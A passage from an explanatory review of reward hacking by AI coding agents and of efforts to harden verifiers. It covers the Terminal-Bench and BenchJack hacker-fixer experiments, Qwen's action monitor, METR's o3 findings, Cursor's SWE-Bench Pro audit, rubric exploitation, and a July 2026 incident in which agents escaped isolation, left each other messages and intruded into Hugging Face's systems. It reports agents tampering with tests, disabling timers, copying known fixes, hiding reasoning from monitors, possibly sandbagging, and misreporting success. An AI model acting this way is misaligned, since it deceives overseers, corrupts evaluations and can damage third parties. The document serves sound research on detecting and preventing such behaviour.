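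The documented attacks on Terminal-Bench were so persistent because the agent and the tests shared a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and programs. An agent with full control of the container could change almost anything the tests used. Before they started patching, Zeng and colleagues removed this possibility by running the tests in a new container and copying over only the files the agent was supposed to produce.

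The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had done the hardening.

| State of the verifier | Attacks without hints | Documented attacks | Attacks with access to the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate container, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of patching | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
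| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the documented attacks. When Zeng and colleagues patched the verifiers without separating them, 82% of those attacks still succeeded at the end.

Against attacks without hints, the first five rounds of patching cut the success rate by 17 points and the next ten cut it by only one. This looks more like the case in which the difficulty of faking levels off than the one in which it keeps doubling. When attackers could read the code, their success rate was still falling after 15 rounds, but more slowly, and most of their attempts still succeeded. The cost of more rounds isn't much of an obstacle, since the model calls for the whole process came to about $1.45 per task.

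The patched verifiers rejected far less honest work than in the earlier experiment. Each patch had to pass a review by another model, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and let a new solver through. Removing all three checks lowered the success rate of attackers with access to the code only slightly, from 63% to 58%, and only 71% of honest attempts passed.

The new solver could catch problems that the collection of old solutions missed. In an image-classification task, one patch shortened the list of files that the verifier received, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A new solver then wrote an honest program that failed because it needed a file missing from the shorter list. The fixer put that file back and kept the other defences.

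These precautions worked less well on 155 automatically generated tasks from another benchmark, SETA. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, and Claude Opus 5's attacks without hints still succeeded 35% of the time.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the value of separation across a wider range of benchmarks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code and build an attack that scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. On nine of them, its attacks succeeded on about 90% or more of the tasks.

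A second agent then patched each benchmark. The original attacks almost all stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions afresh, the results varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Tasks beaten before patching | Tasks beaten by a new attack after one patch | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | No proof needed to call a task impossible |
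| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still ran in the agent's environment |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Grader trusted test results that the agent could forge |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Agent's code ran inside the grader |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Grader trusted test results that the agent could forge |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Agent had full control of a shared container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Agent had full control of a shared container |
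| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Answers recoverable from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Agent had full control of a shared container |

Wang, Li and colleagues continued patching the first four benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could beat fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. They conclude that patches are most likely to hold when the grader's evidence comes from a process or container that the agent doesn't control. If the agent and grader share an environment, the agent can replace a patched file just as it could replace the original.

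Stronger separation between the agent and the grading can protect more tasks from attack, as SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified show. Both benchmarks test fixes to real software. The patched version of Pro closed off the network, made the workspace read-only, and interpreted the test results outside the agent's container. BenchJack's new attack then worked on 23% of Pro's tasks, compared with 80% of Verified's. The Pro tasks where it worked all came from Python projects, where the agent could still add a file that changed how the tests ran.

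Separating the agent from the answers isn't enough when the answers are available elsewhere. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning skills, moved its answers out of the agent's reach. But the benchmark draws on old public competitions, so BenchJack could download the original data and match it to the test questions, which no patch to the scoring code can prevent.

BenchJack's loop has an attacker and a defender but no solver to check that honest work still passes. This omission is important given Zhong and colleagues' experience with KernelBench.

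The two projects got very different results on Terminal-Bench partly because their attackers differed. In Zhong and colleagues' test, 17% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints succeeded after hardening, while BenchJack beat 95% of the tasks in its patched version. Gemini attacked each task separately and couldn't see the tests, whereas BenchJack could study the whole benchmark and reuse one attack across tasks. A model in training starts out more like Gemini but gets far more attempts. None of these teams trained a model against its patched verifiers.

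### Passing less to the verifier

Separation works better when the agent has little to submit. A KernelBench solution is a single program file that must produce certain numbers quickly. A Terminal-Bench task may involve reconfiguring an entire computer, which gives the agent many more ways to influence what the tests measure.

Zeng and colleagues could measure how much this matters because they let their fixers shorten the list of files sent to the verifier. After hardening, attackers with access to the code succeeded 63% of the time when the fixers could change the list, and 87% of the time when the fixers had to keep the initial list.

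In one task, the agent had to correct a function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The original list covered the whole working directory, including the tests, so an agent could replace the tests with its own. The fixer restricted the list to the one file that needed correcting and added tests that the agent couldn't edit. The hacker then used that file to disable the comparison tools the new tests depended on. Several rounds later, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three of its attacks, even though it could read the code. It had succeeded in all three against a version patched only once.

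A short list can't prevent every attack of this kind, because the verifier still has to run the agent's program. If the agent submits a number or a table instead, the verifier can compare it without running anything.

### Work that leaves no trace

Even a well-protected verifier can judge only what it can observe. Sometimes the difference between honest and fake work is observable, but the tests don't check for it. One task in Zhong and colleagues' audit asked for a repair to a script that copies disk images. An agent replaced the script with a command that gave the original file a second name. The tests confirmed that the copy existed and matched the original, which it had to, because both names referred to the same file. A better test would change the original and check whether the copy changed too.

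In other cases, developers have to test the work in a more realistic setting. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs programs for graphics chips inside a complete AI system, instead of timing them alone, and measures the system's response time and accuracy. A program that postpones its calculations to fool a timer will either slow the system's response or make its answers wrong. The program also has no access to the processes that take these measurements.

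Neither approach would help with a Terminal-Bench task about secure deletion. Ordinary deletion removes a file's name but may leave its contents recoverable on the disk, so the task asked the agent to overwrite the contents several times before deleting the file. The tests ran in a container with no access to the underlying disk. They could check that the file was gone, but couldn't distinguish an agent that had overwritten it first from one that had simply deleted it.

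No patch to those tests can separate the two. If *s* is everything a verifier can observe and *V*(*s*) is its verdict, then

$$s_{\text{honest}} = s_{\text{fake}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(s_{\text{honest}}) = V(s_{\text{fake}})$$

A verifier that rejects the fake must also reject the honest work. Adding a hundred more verifiers that all observe the same *s* doesn't help, and neither does replacing them with a smarter judge. Ordinary deletion also takes less effort than overwriting, so the fake remains easier however many such checks developers add.

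Zhong and colleagues conclude that tasks like this need a different evaluation environment. For example, the verifier could examine the disk itself. It could also read a log of the agent's commands, as long as the agent could not edit the log or replace the overwriting program with one that did nothing.

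## What happened when shortcuts were closed during training and testing?

Those experiments tested finished models. In 2026 the Qwen team twice described closing shortcuts while a model was still learning to use them.

The earlier account is in their *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The team trained it on real bugs that developers had fixed on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each project came with its version history, which in tasks like these can include the fix, so the team deleted the links and labels that led to later versions.

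Later in training, the agents learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or to download a fresh copy. The team responded by blocking any command that contained both a link to the project and the name of a download tool, and by telling the agent which action was off limits. They didn't cut off the internet because agents need it to install software and read documentation. After reading logs by hand, they reported that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating.

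The model kept improving with the block in place, and its average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130. Longer attempts are consistent with real debugging, since copying a fix takes few steps. But the team gave no cheating rates from before or after the block, and the rule stops only the commands that match it, so an agent that found the fix on another website would get past it.

Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a similar experience at Poolside, another AI developer, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Over one weekend of training, a Poolside model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so the evaluators suspected a hack and found that the agent was reading the fix from the version history. Removing that history was easy, but a review of further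 attempts showed that this was only the most obvious of several hacks.

### Following the agent's actions

For *The Verification Horizon*, published in June 2026, the Qwen team used tasks from which they had already removed later versions in the project histories. They had also switched off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. They then sorted what the model Qwen-Turbo did on its training tasks, where 60% of its attempts passed, into overlapping categories.

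| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted its code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaped its fix around the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampered with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked for fixes outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved material containing the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
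| Tampered with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Agents still searched the version history in a fifth of their attempts, but those attempts passed slightly less often than average. The same was true of every behaviour that relied on a weakness in the environment. Attempts in which the agent looked for the answer elsewhere passed more often than average, and retrieving the solution raised the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

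The Qwen team conclude that patching the environment removed much of the reward for the older tricks. That is plausible, but the pass rates don't prove it. Agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck, so attempts with tampering could pass less often even if the tampering helped. Nearly half of those attempts still passed, and training would have reinforced the tampering along with everything else in them.

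Active searching is harder to prevent in advance because the agent chooses where to look. The team therefore added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including the agent's commands, downloads and edits. If the log matches a pattern on a list of suspicious behaviours, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, the training procedure penalises that attempt. An AI reviewer regularly studies recent attempts, and the team updates the list with any new trick that keeps recurring. This resembles the hacker-fixer loops, except that the model in training plays the hacker.

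The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and compared the results on three benchmarks. In the table below, shortcut passes triggered the monitor and clean passes didn't. The last two columns give the total for both kinds of pass.

| Benchmark | Shortcut passes, no monitor | Shortcut passes, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
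|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% | 77.84% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% | 74.49% | 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% | 54.04% | 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. About seven clean passes replaced every ten shortcut passes that disappeared. A developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although about 42% of its passes came from shortcuts.

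Most of the gain seems to come from the model attempting the work without shortcuts more often, rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. Among attempts with no detected shortcut, about 65% passed without the monitor and about 61% passed with it. The monitored group probably includes more hard tasks, since it covers nearly all attempts, while the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mostly on the harder bugs.

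The unmonitored run also matched Moya and colleagues' prediction that reward would stay high while correct work declined. Late in training, the model's clean pass rate fell sharply, but shortcuts kept its overall pass rate high.

The experiment's main weakness is that the same monitor guided the training and measured the result, so any hack it couldn't detect would count as a clean pass. The drop in the total pass rate is some evidence against widespread evasion, because a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts would probably have kept more of its old score. A stronger test would block access to the internet and the version history completely and measure how many of the clean passes remain.

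### Punishing a hack or patching the hole

A year earlier, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, had warned against simply penalising every hack that a monitor detects. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that doing so also rewards hacks that are hard to detect.

Suppose a model looks up the answer in 5% of its attempts and uses a subtler trick in 0.1%, and both always pass the tests. Without a monitor, the model is rewarded for lookups 50 times as often as for the subtler trick. If a monitor catches 90% of lookups but only 10% of the subtler tricks, and caught attempts get no reward, the model is rewarded for lookups in 0.5% of attempts and for the subtler trick in 0.09%, which is less than six times as often. If training then makes lookups rare, the subtler trick may become the one rewarded most often.

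A 2025 experiment at OpenAI by Bowen Baker and colleagues is the best-known evidence for this concern. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model, called a monitor, can read it for signs of cheating. In the excerpts that Rogero reproduces, the models openly discuss hacking the tests. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the models could learn to obscure their reasoning while continuing to hack.

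The Qwen monitor is less exposed to this problem because it checks actions. A model can leave a download out of its written reasoning, but the download still appears in the log. However, the model can evade the monitor by choosing an action that isn't on the monitor's list, so the team keep revising the list.

METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then changing the scoring so that they no longer work. A team at Meta did something like this with GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks every change an agent makes against a reference solution. Details such as email addresses must match exactly, while a judge model assesses text that can be worded differently. Of the runs the verifier accepted from a set of 450 labelled by people, 99% were correct, compared with 53%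 for a judge model alone.

When the researchers trained an agent against an early version of this verifier, the agent learned to exploit it. On tasks that needed only a written answer, the agent filled its answer with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers then added a check on answer style to every task. In follow-up training runs, this stopped the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking.

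This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because the developers needed only one general check. But the conditions were favourable. The agent could submit only a message, and the fake looked nothing like a normal answer, so a check on style could catch it without rejecting much honest work. Froger and colleagues don't report how long the follow-up runs were, and a less conspicuous exploit might take longer to appear.

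Developers who use a different approach, inoculation prompting, accept that some hacks will get past their verifiers. Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack in training also became more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitors and sabotage safety research. The developers therefore tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. When the model hacks, it is following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. The developers also see where their verifiers are weak.

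According to Rogero, inoculation has worked better than training on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works, and later work has found gaps in the protection. It also doesn't improve the work itself, since a hard-coded SymPy fix would still pass the visible test and earn reward. Inoculation is meant to keep a habit of gaming tests from turning into something worse, so it complements better verifiers but can't replace them.

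### Cheating on work the model could have done

METR's 2025 report also gives early rates of cheating outside training. OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

The difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench but usually not on HCAST, though RE-Bench is also harder. In one example, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it found the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that, and disabled the timer used to measure the program's speed.

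This doesn't seem to have been a misunderstanding. METR showed o3 that plan and asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs, both with the original instructions and with an added request not to cheat. Other wordings gave rates between 70% and 95%. METR ran each version only 20 times, so these differences may be chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

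In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool and the coding model Composer, published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit of a newer model on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor, which wasn't shown which attempts had passed, judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

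In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the version history. One agent came across a copy of the benchmark that showed the hidden tests and the correct fix. Another tried to reproduce the bug with the software installed on its machine, but the bug didn't appear because that software was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that the bug was old and went looking for the fix.

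Jain then removed the version history and blocked all internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes came from retrieved fixes, those accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, and its own work accounted for the other 32. It still scored 73 when it could no longer look up the answers, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. This is close to the share of shortcut passes that clean ones replaced in the Qwen experiment, although Jain only restricted the agent during the test and did no further training.

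When Jain blocked copying, the agent usually did the work, so much of this cheating happened because copying was easier, not because the agent was unable to do the task. That supports the optimistic view for tasks within a model's ability. The comparison is approximate, because the auditor may have misjudged some attempts, and blocking the internet also prevents honest uses, such as reading documentation.

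*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a corrected version of the same benchmark, produced a similar result. Researchers at two Chinese universities and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory developed it and identified four ways of reward hacking. When they closed the leaks, the score of one of the highest-ranked models fell by 21.48 percentage points, according to a summary of the 2026 paper.

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests.

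| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting every hack as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, since the Cursor audit suggests that models often cheat on tasks they could have solved. Discarding the hacks removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks. A developer can get a good estimate only by fixing the tasks and running them again.

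### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known case of reward hacking happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause.

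The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have no solution. Agents working separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they continued their intrusion for days because they thought the grader might run a second check. They had read a public description of the test in which the grader also checks whether the agent found the answer by the intended method, and they concluded that their answers might not count. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so continuing would not have raised their scores.

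The agents' response is evidence against the idea that more verifiers lead to honest work. The extra verifier made faking harder, but the agents had no honest alternative, so they put more effort into faking, which did far more damage than the original cheating. A stricter grader is a safe improvement only if the agent can do the task, or can stop and report that it can't.

OpenAI's security staff closed one of the routes in early July without realising how the agents were using it, and the agents found others within days. OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had then reinforced them.

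OpenAI had safeguards that it didn't use in these tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' models run with, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Both results come from looking back at a known incident, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new one.

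OpenAI is now training models with graders that also look at how an agent completed a task. The graders reward the agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. These rewards serve the same purpose as the appeals in the court-like design from August 2026.

### Do stronger models undo the gains?

Cursor's results suggest that they can. Jain compared several models, each at its highest listed effort setting, on SWE-bench Multilingual with normal access and with the leaks closed.

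| Model | Score with normal access | Score with leaks closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |

On the same benchmark, the normal score rose by almost 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, but by only 6 points when the leaks were closed. The leaks made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's score but added 9 points to Opus 4.8's. The GPT models don't show this trend.

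Other studies differ on whether more capable models take shortcuts more or less often. Rogero's review reports that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks no model can pass honestly, though Claude models were an exception. On SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, more capable models hacked less.

System cards, the documents that developers publish about the testing of new models, also point both ways. In April 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. Yet it hacked less than Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that were impossible to do honestly, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the card:

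| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Telling the models not to hack helped Mythos Preview much more than it helped Opus 4.6, which hacked more often on the computer tasks when given that instruction. Mythos Preview's improvement was clearer than the one METR saw with o3, though one coding attempt in five was still a hack.

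OpenAI's models got worse and then apparently better. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, R&D World reported. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, according to the company. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems.

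These rates are hard to combine into a single trend because they vary much more between tests than between successive models on the same test. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the leaks in Cursor's experiment. But it hacked 45% of the impossible coding problems and tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode, according to METR figures that Rogero cites.

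Part of the disagreement may also arise because a stronger model needs shortcuts less often but is better at finding them. In the invented figures below, a model cheats only when it can't do the task honestly.

| Model and tasks | Solved honestly | Finds a shortcut for the rest | Passes by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Middling model | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong model | 95% | 80% | 4% |
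| Strong model, harder tasks | 50% | 80% | 40% |

On the original tasks, cheating rises with capability and then falls. A study could therefore show more capable models cheating more or less, depending on whether it compared the weak and middling models or the middling and strong ones. When developers give the strong model harder work, its cheating rate rises again. Rogero describes a similar result on another benchmark, where models that didn't hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. Real models may cheat more than the models in this example, because they also take shortcuts on tasks they could solve.

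A falling rate can also mean that a model has become better at hiding. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee who works on monitoring and is "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like.

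Neither METR's concern nor this remark shows that Astra hides its cheating. Halving the flags would be a real improvement if the monitor still catches as large a share of the problems. OpenAI could check this with a monitor that had no role in training, or by comparing Astra's scores before and after closing leaks, as Jain did. Those results would be especially useful for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out after all the studies described here.

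### Fewer hacks can still do more harm

The number of hacks can also fall while the total harm they do rises. Suppose one model hacks 40 times in a thousand attempts, and each hack does the user 1 unit of harm, for a total of 40. A newer model hacks only ten times in a thousand attempts, but nine of those hacks do 1 unit of harm each and the tenth does 500, for a total of 509.

Closing shortcuts could cause such a change, because the easiest ones to close are often the least harmful. An agent that copies a fix from a public website gets a misleading score but damages nothing. If a developer blocks that website, most attempts may become honest, as they did in Cursor's experiment, but a few agents may try a more elaborate and harmful route. OpenAI says most hacks it sees are still simple shortcuts, but that hacks have become more complex as its models have improved.

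In 2025 METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign. The models used obvious tricks, and their programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice. The July 2026 incident also began with models trying to pass a test, but it ended with intrusions into another company's systems. The outcomes differed partly because of the models' abilities and partly because of what they could access.

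Serious cases also occur outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined coding sessions with real users, looking for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2% of the sessions to contain flagrant or highly consequential examples.

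## Can a check capture what the user meant?

A model can avoid every shortcut and still leave out something the user needed. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the rule requires sellers to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent didn't mention this deadline, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

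Anna couldn't ask about a deadline she didn't know existed, though she would surely have wanted to hear about it. *The Verification Horizon* treats this as a general problem. People often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that lacks some of it, and such results are hard to predict. They also leave out expectations they take for granted, such as a bug fix not deleting their files, because there are too many to list.

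An unstated requirement can be easy to check. Once a tax expert has noticed Anna's deadline, a rubric can include it, and a judge model can check whether an answer mentions it. The hard part is identifying every other client's unstated requirements before something goes wrong.

### Unclear instructions and mismatched tests

A requirement can get lost between the user and the instructions, or between the instructions and the check. In the SymPy task, the bug report included a request for the missing zero, so a test that tries only one set of numbers checks a stated requirement badly. The report contained nothing about speed. Developers can often repair a bad check by rereading the instructions, but they have to ask the user or guess to find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

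The Qwen team uses an AI judge to screen training tasks built from real software fixes. The judge explores each task's files and tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests had nothing to do with the described task, and others accepted only output that reproduced a typo in the original code.

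The judge was better at judging whether the instructions were clear than at matching them to the tests. The team compared its verdicts with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The best scores were 94.7 for clarity and 81.2 for matching. So even a written requirement can be hard to match to a set of tests.

Training on the screened tasks raised a Qwen model's scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Screening makes the rewards more reliable partly by removing vague requests, which real users will keep making.

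### Training a model on a rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations don't come with test suites, so developers often train models on rubrics instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., May 2026) examines two ways this can go wrong. The verifier may credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

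The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier judged the answer to meet. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. They measured the results with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. In earlier tests, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% of each.

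Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous measurement, and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
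|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the end of training. The weak verifier's exploitation rate on medical questions rose by a similar amount when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

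The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. A verifier that marks borderline answers inconsistently will start crediting some criteria by chance, many of them wrongly. Some of the 15–28% under the strong verifier may therefore be marking error that the model never learned to exploit. But the rate may also miss some exploitation, because it excludes every criterion that split the panel.

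The verifiers wrongly credited 53,447 criteria in total, for three main reasons:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated.
- In 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. A second rubric judge might therefore share many of the first one's weaknesses, as the judge models in Kohli's and Kim's experiments did.

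Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They gave the model the rubric, collected its answers, and compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities move closer together. This measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. The weak verifier's reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the panel's scores had peaked. But because the measure compares the model only with its own rubric-guided answers, it probably can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

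### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for missing criteria, the researchers asked the same three panel models to compare answers from before and after training on the medical questions with the strong verifier. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 in several respects:

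| Quality | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The model had learned to include more of what the rubrics listed, and its answers had become longer and contained more false statements. The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. In a classification of 12,956 rubric criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be true or to avoid something carried 8.6%. After training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the others.

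It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. Developers can offset this imbalance by giving more weight to accuracy. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for pieces of information and one for containing no false claims. A short, accurate answer with five of the nine pieces scores 6 out of 10, while a long answer with eight pieces and a false claim scores 8. If the criterion about false claims counted more than three times as much as each of the others, the accurate answer would score higher. But the verifier would then have to recognise false claims, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions a topic.

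A stronger verifier reduced the damage, but it didn't produce better answers than the starting model. In the four main runs, replacing the weak verifier with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time.

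These judges are still AI models, and their judgments of overall quality may differ from a patient's or doctor's. The researchers also ran each training setup only once and didn't test whether adding criteria against errors and padding would solve the problem. Their results are good evidence that better marking can't make up for an incomplete rubric, but they don't show how complete a rubric could be.

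### Features that work only on their own

Software specifications can state a requirement that the tests barely check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see a specification and a set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would.

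For example, visible tests for a database might check separately whether it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test would ask for all three in one query. The specification says that the features must work together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

$$\Delta = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on hidden tests}$$

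Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines, so at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

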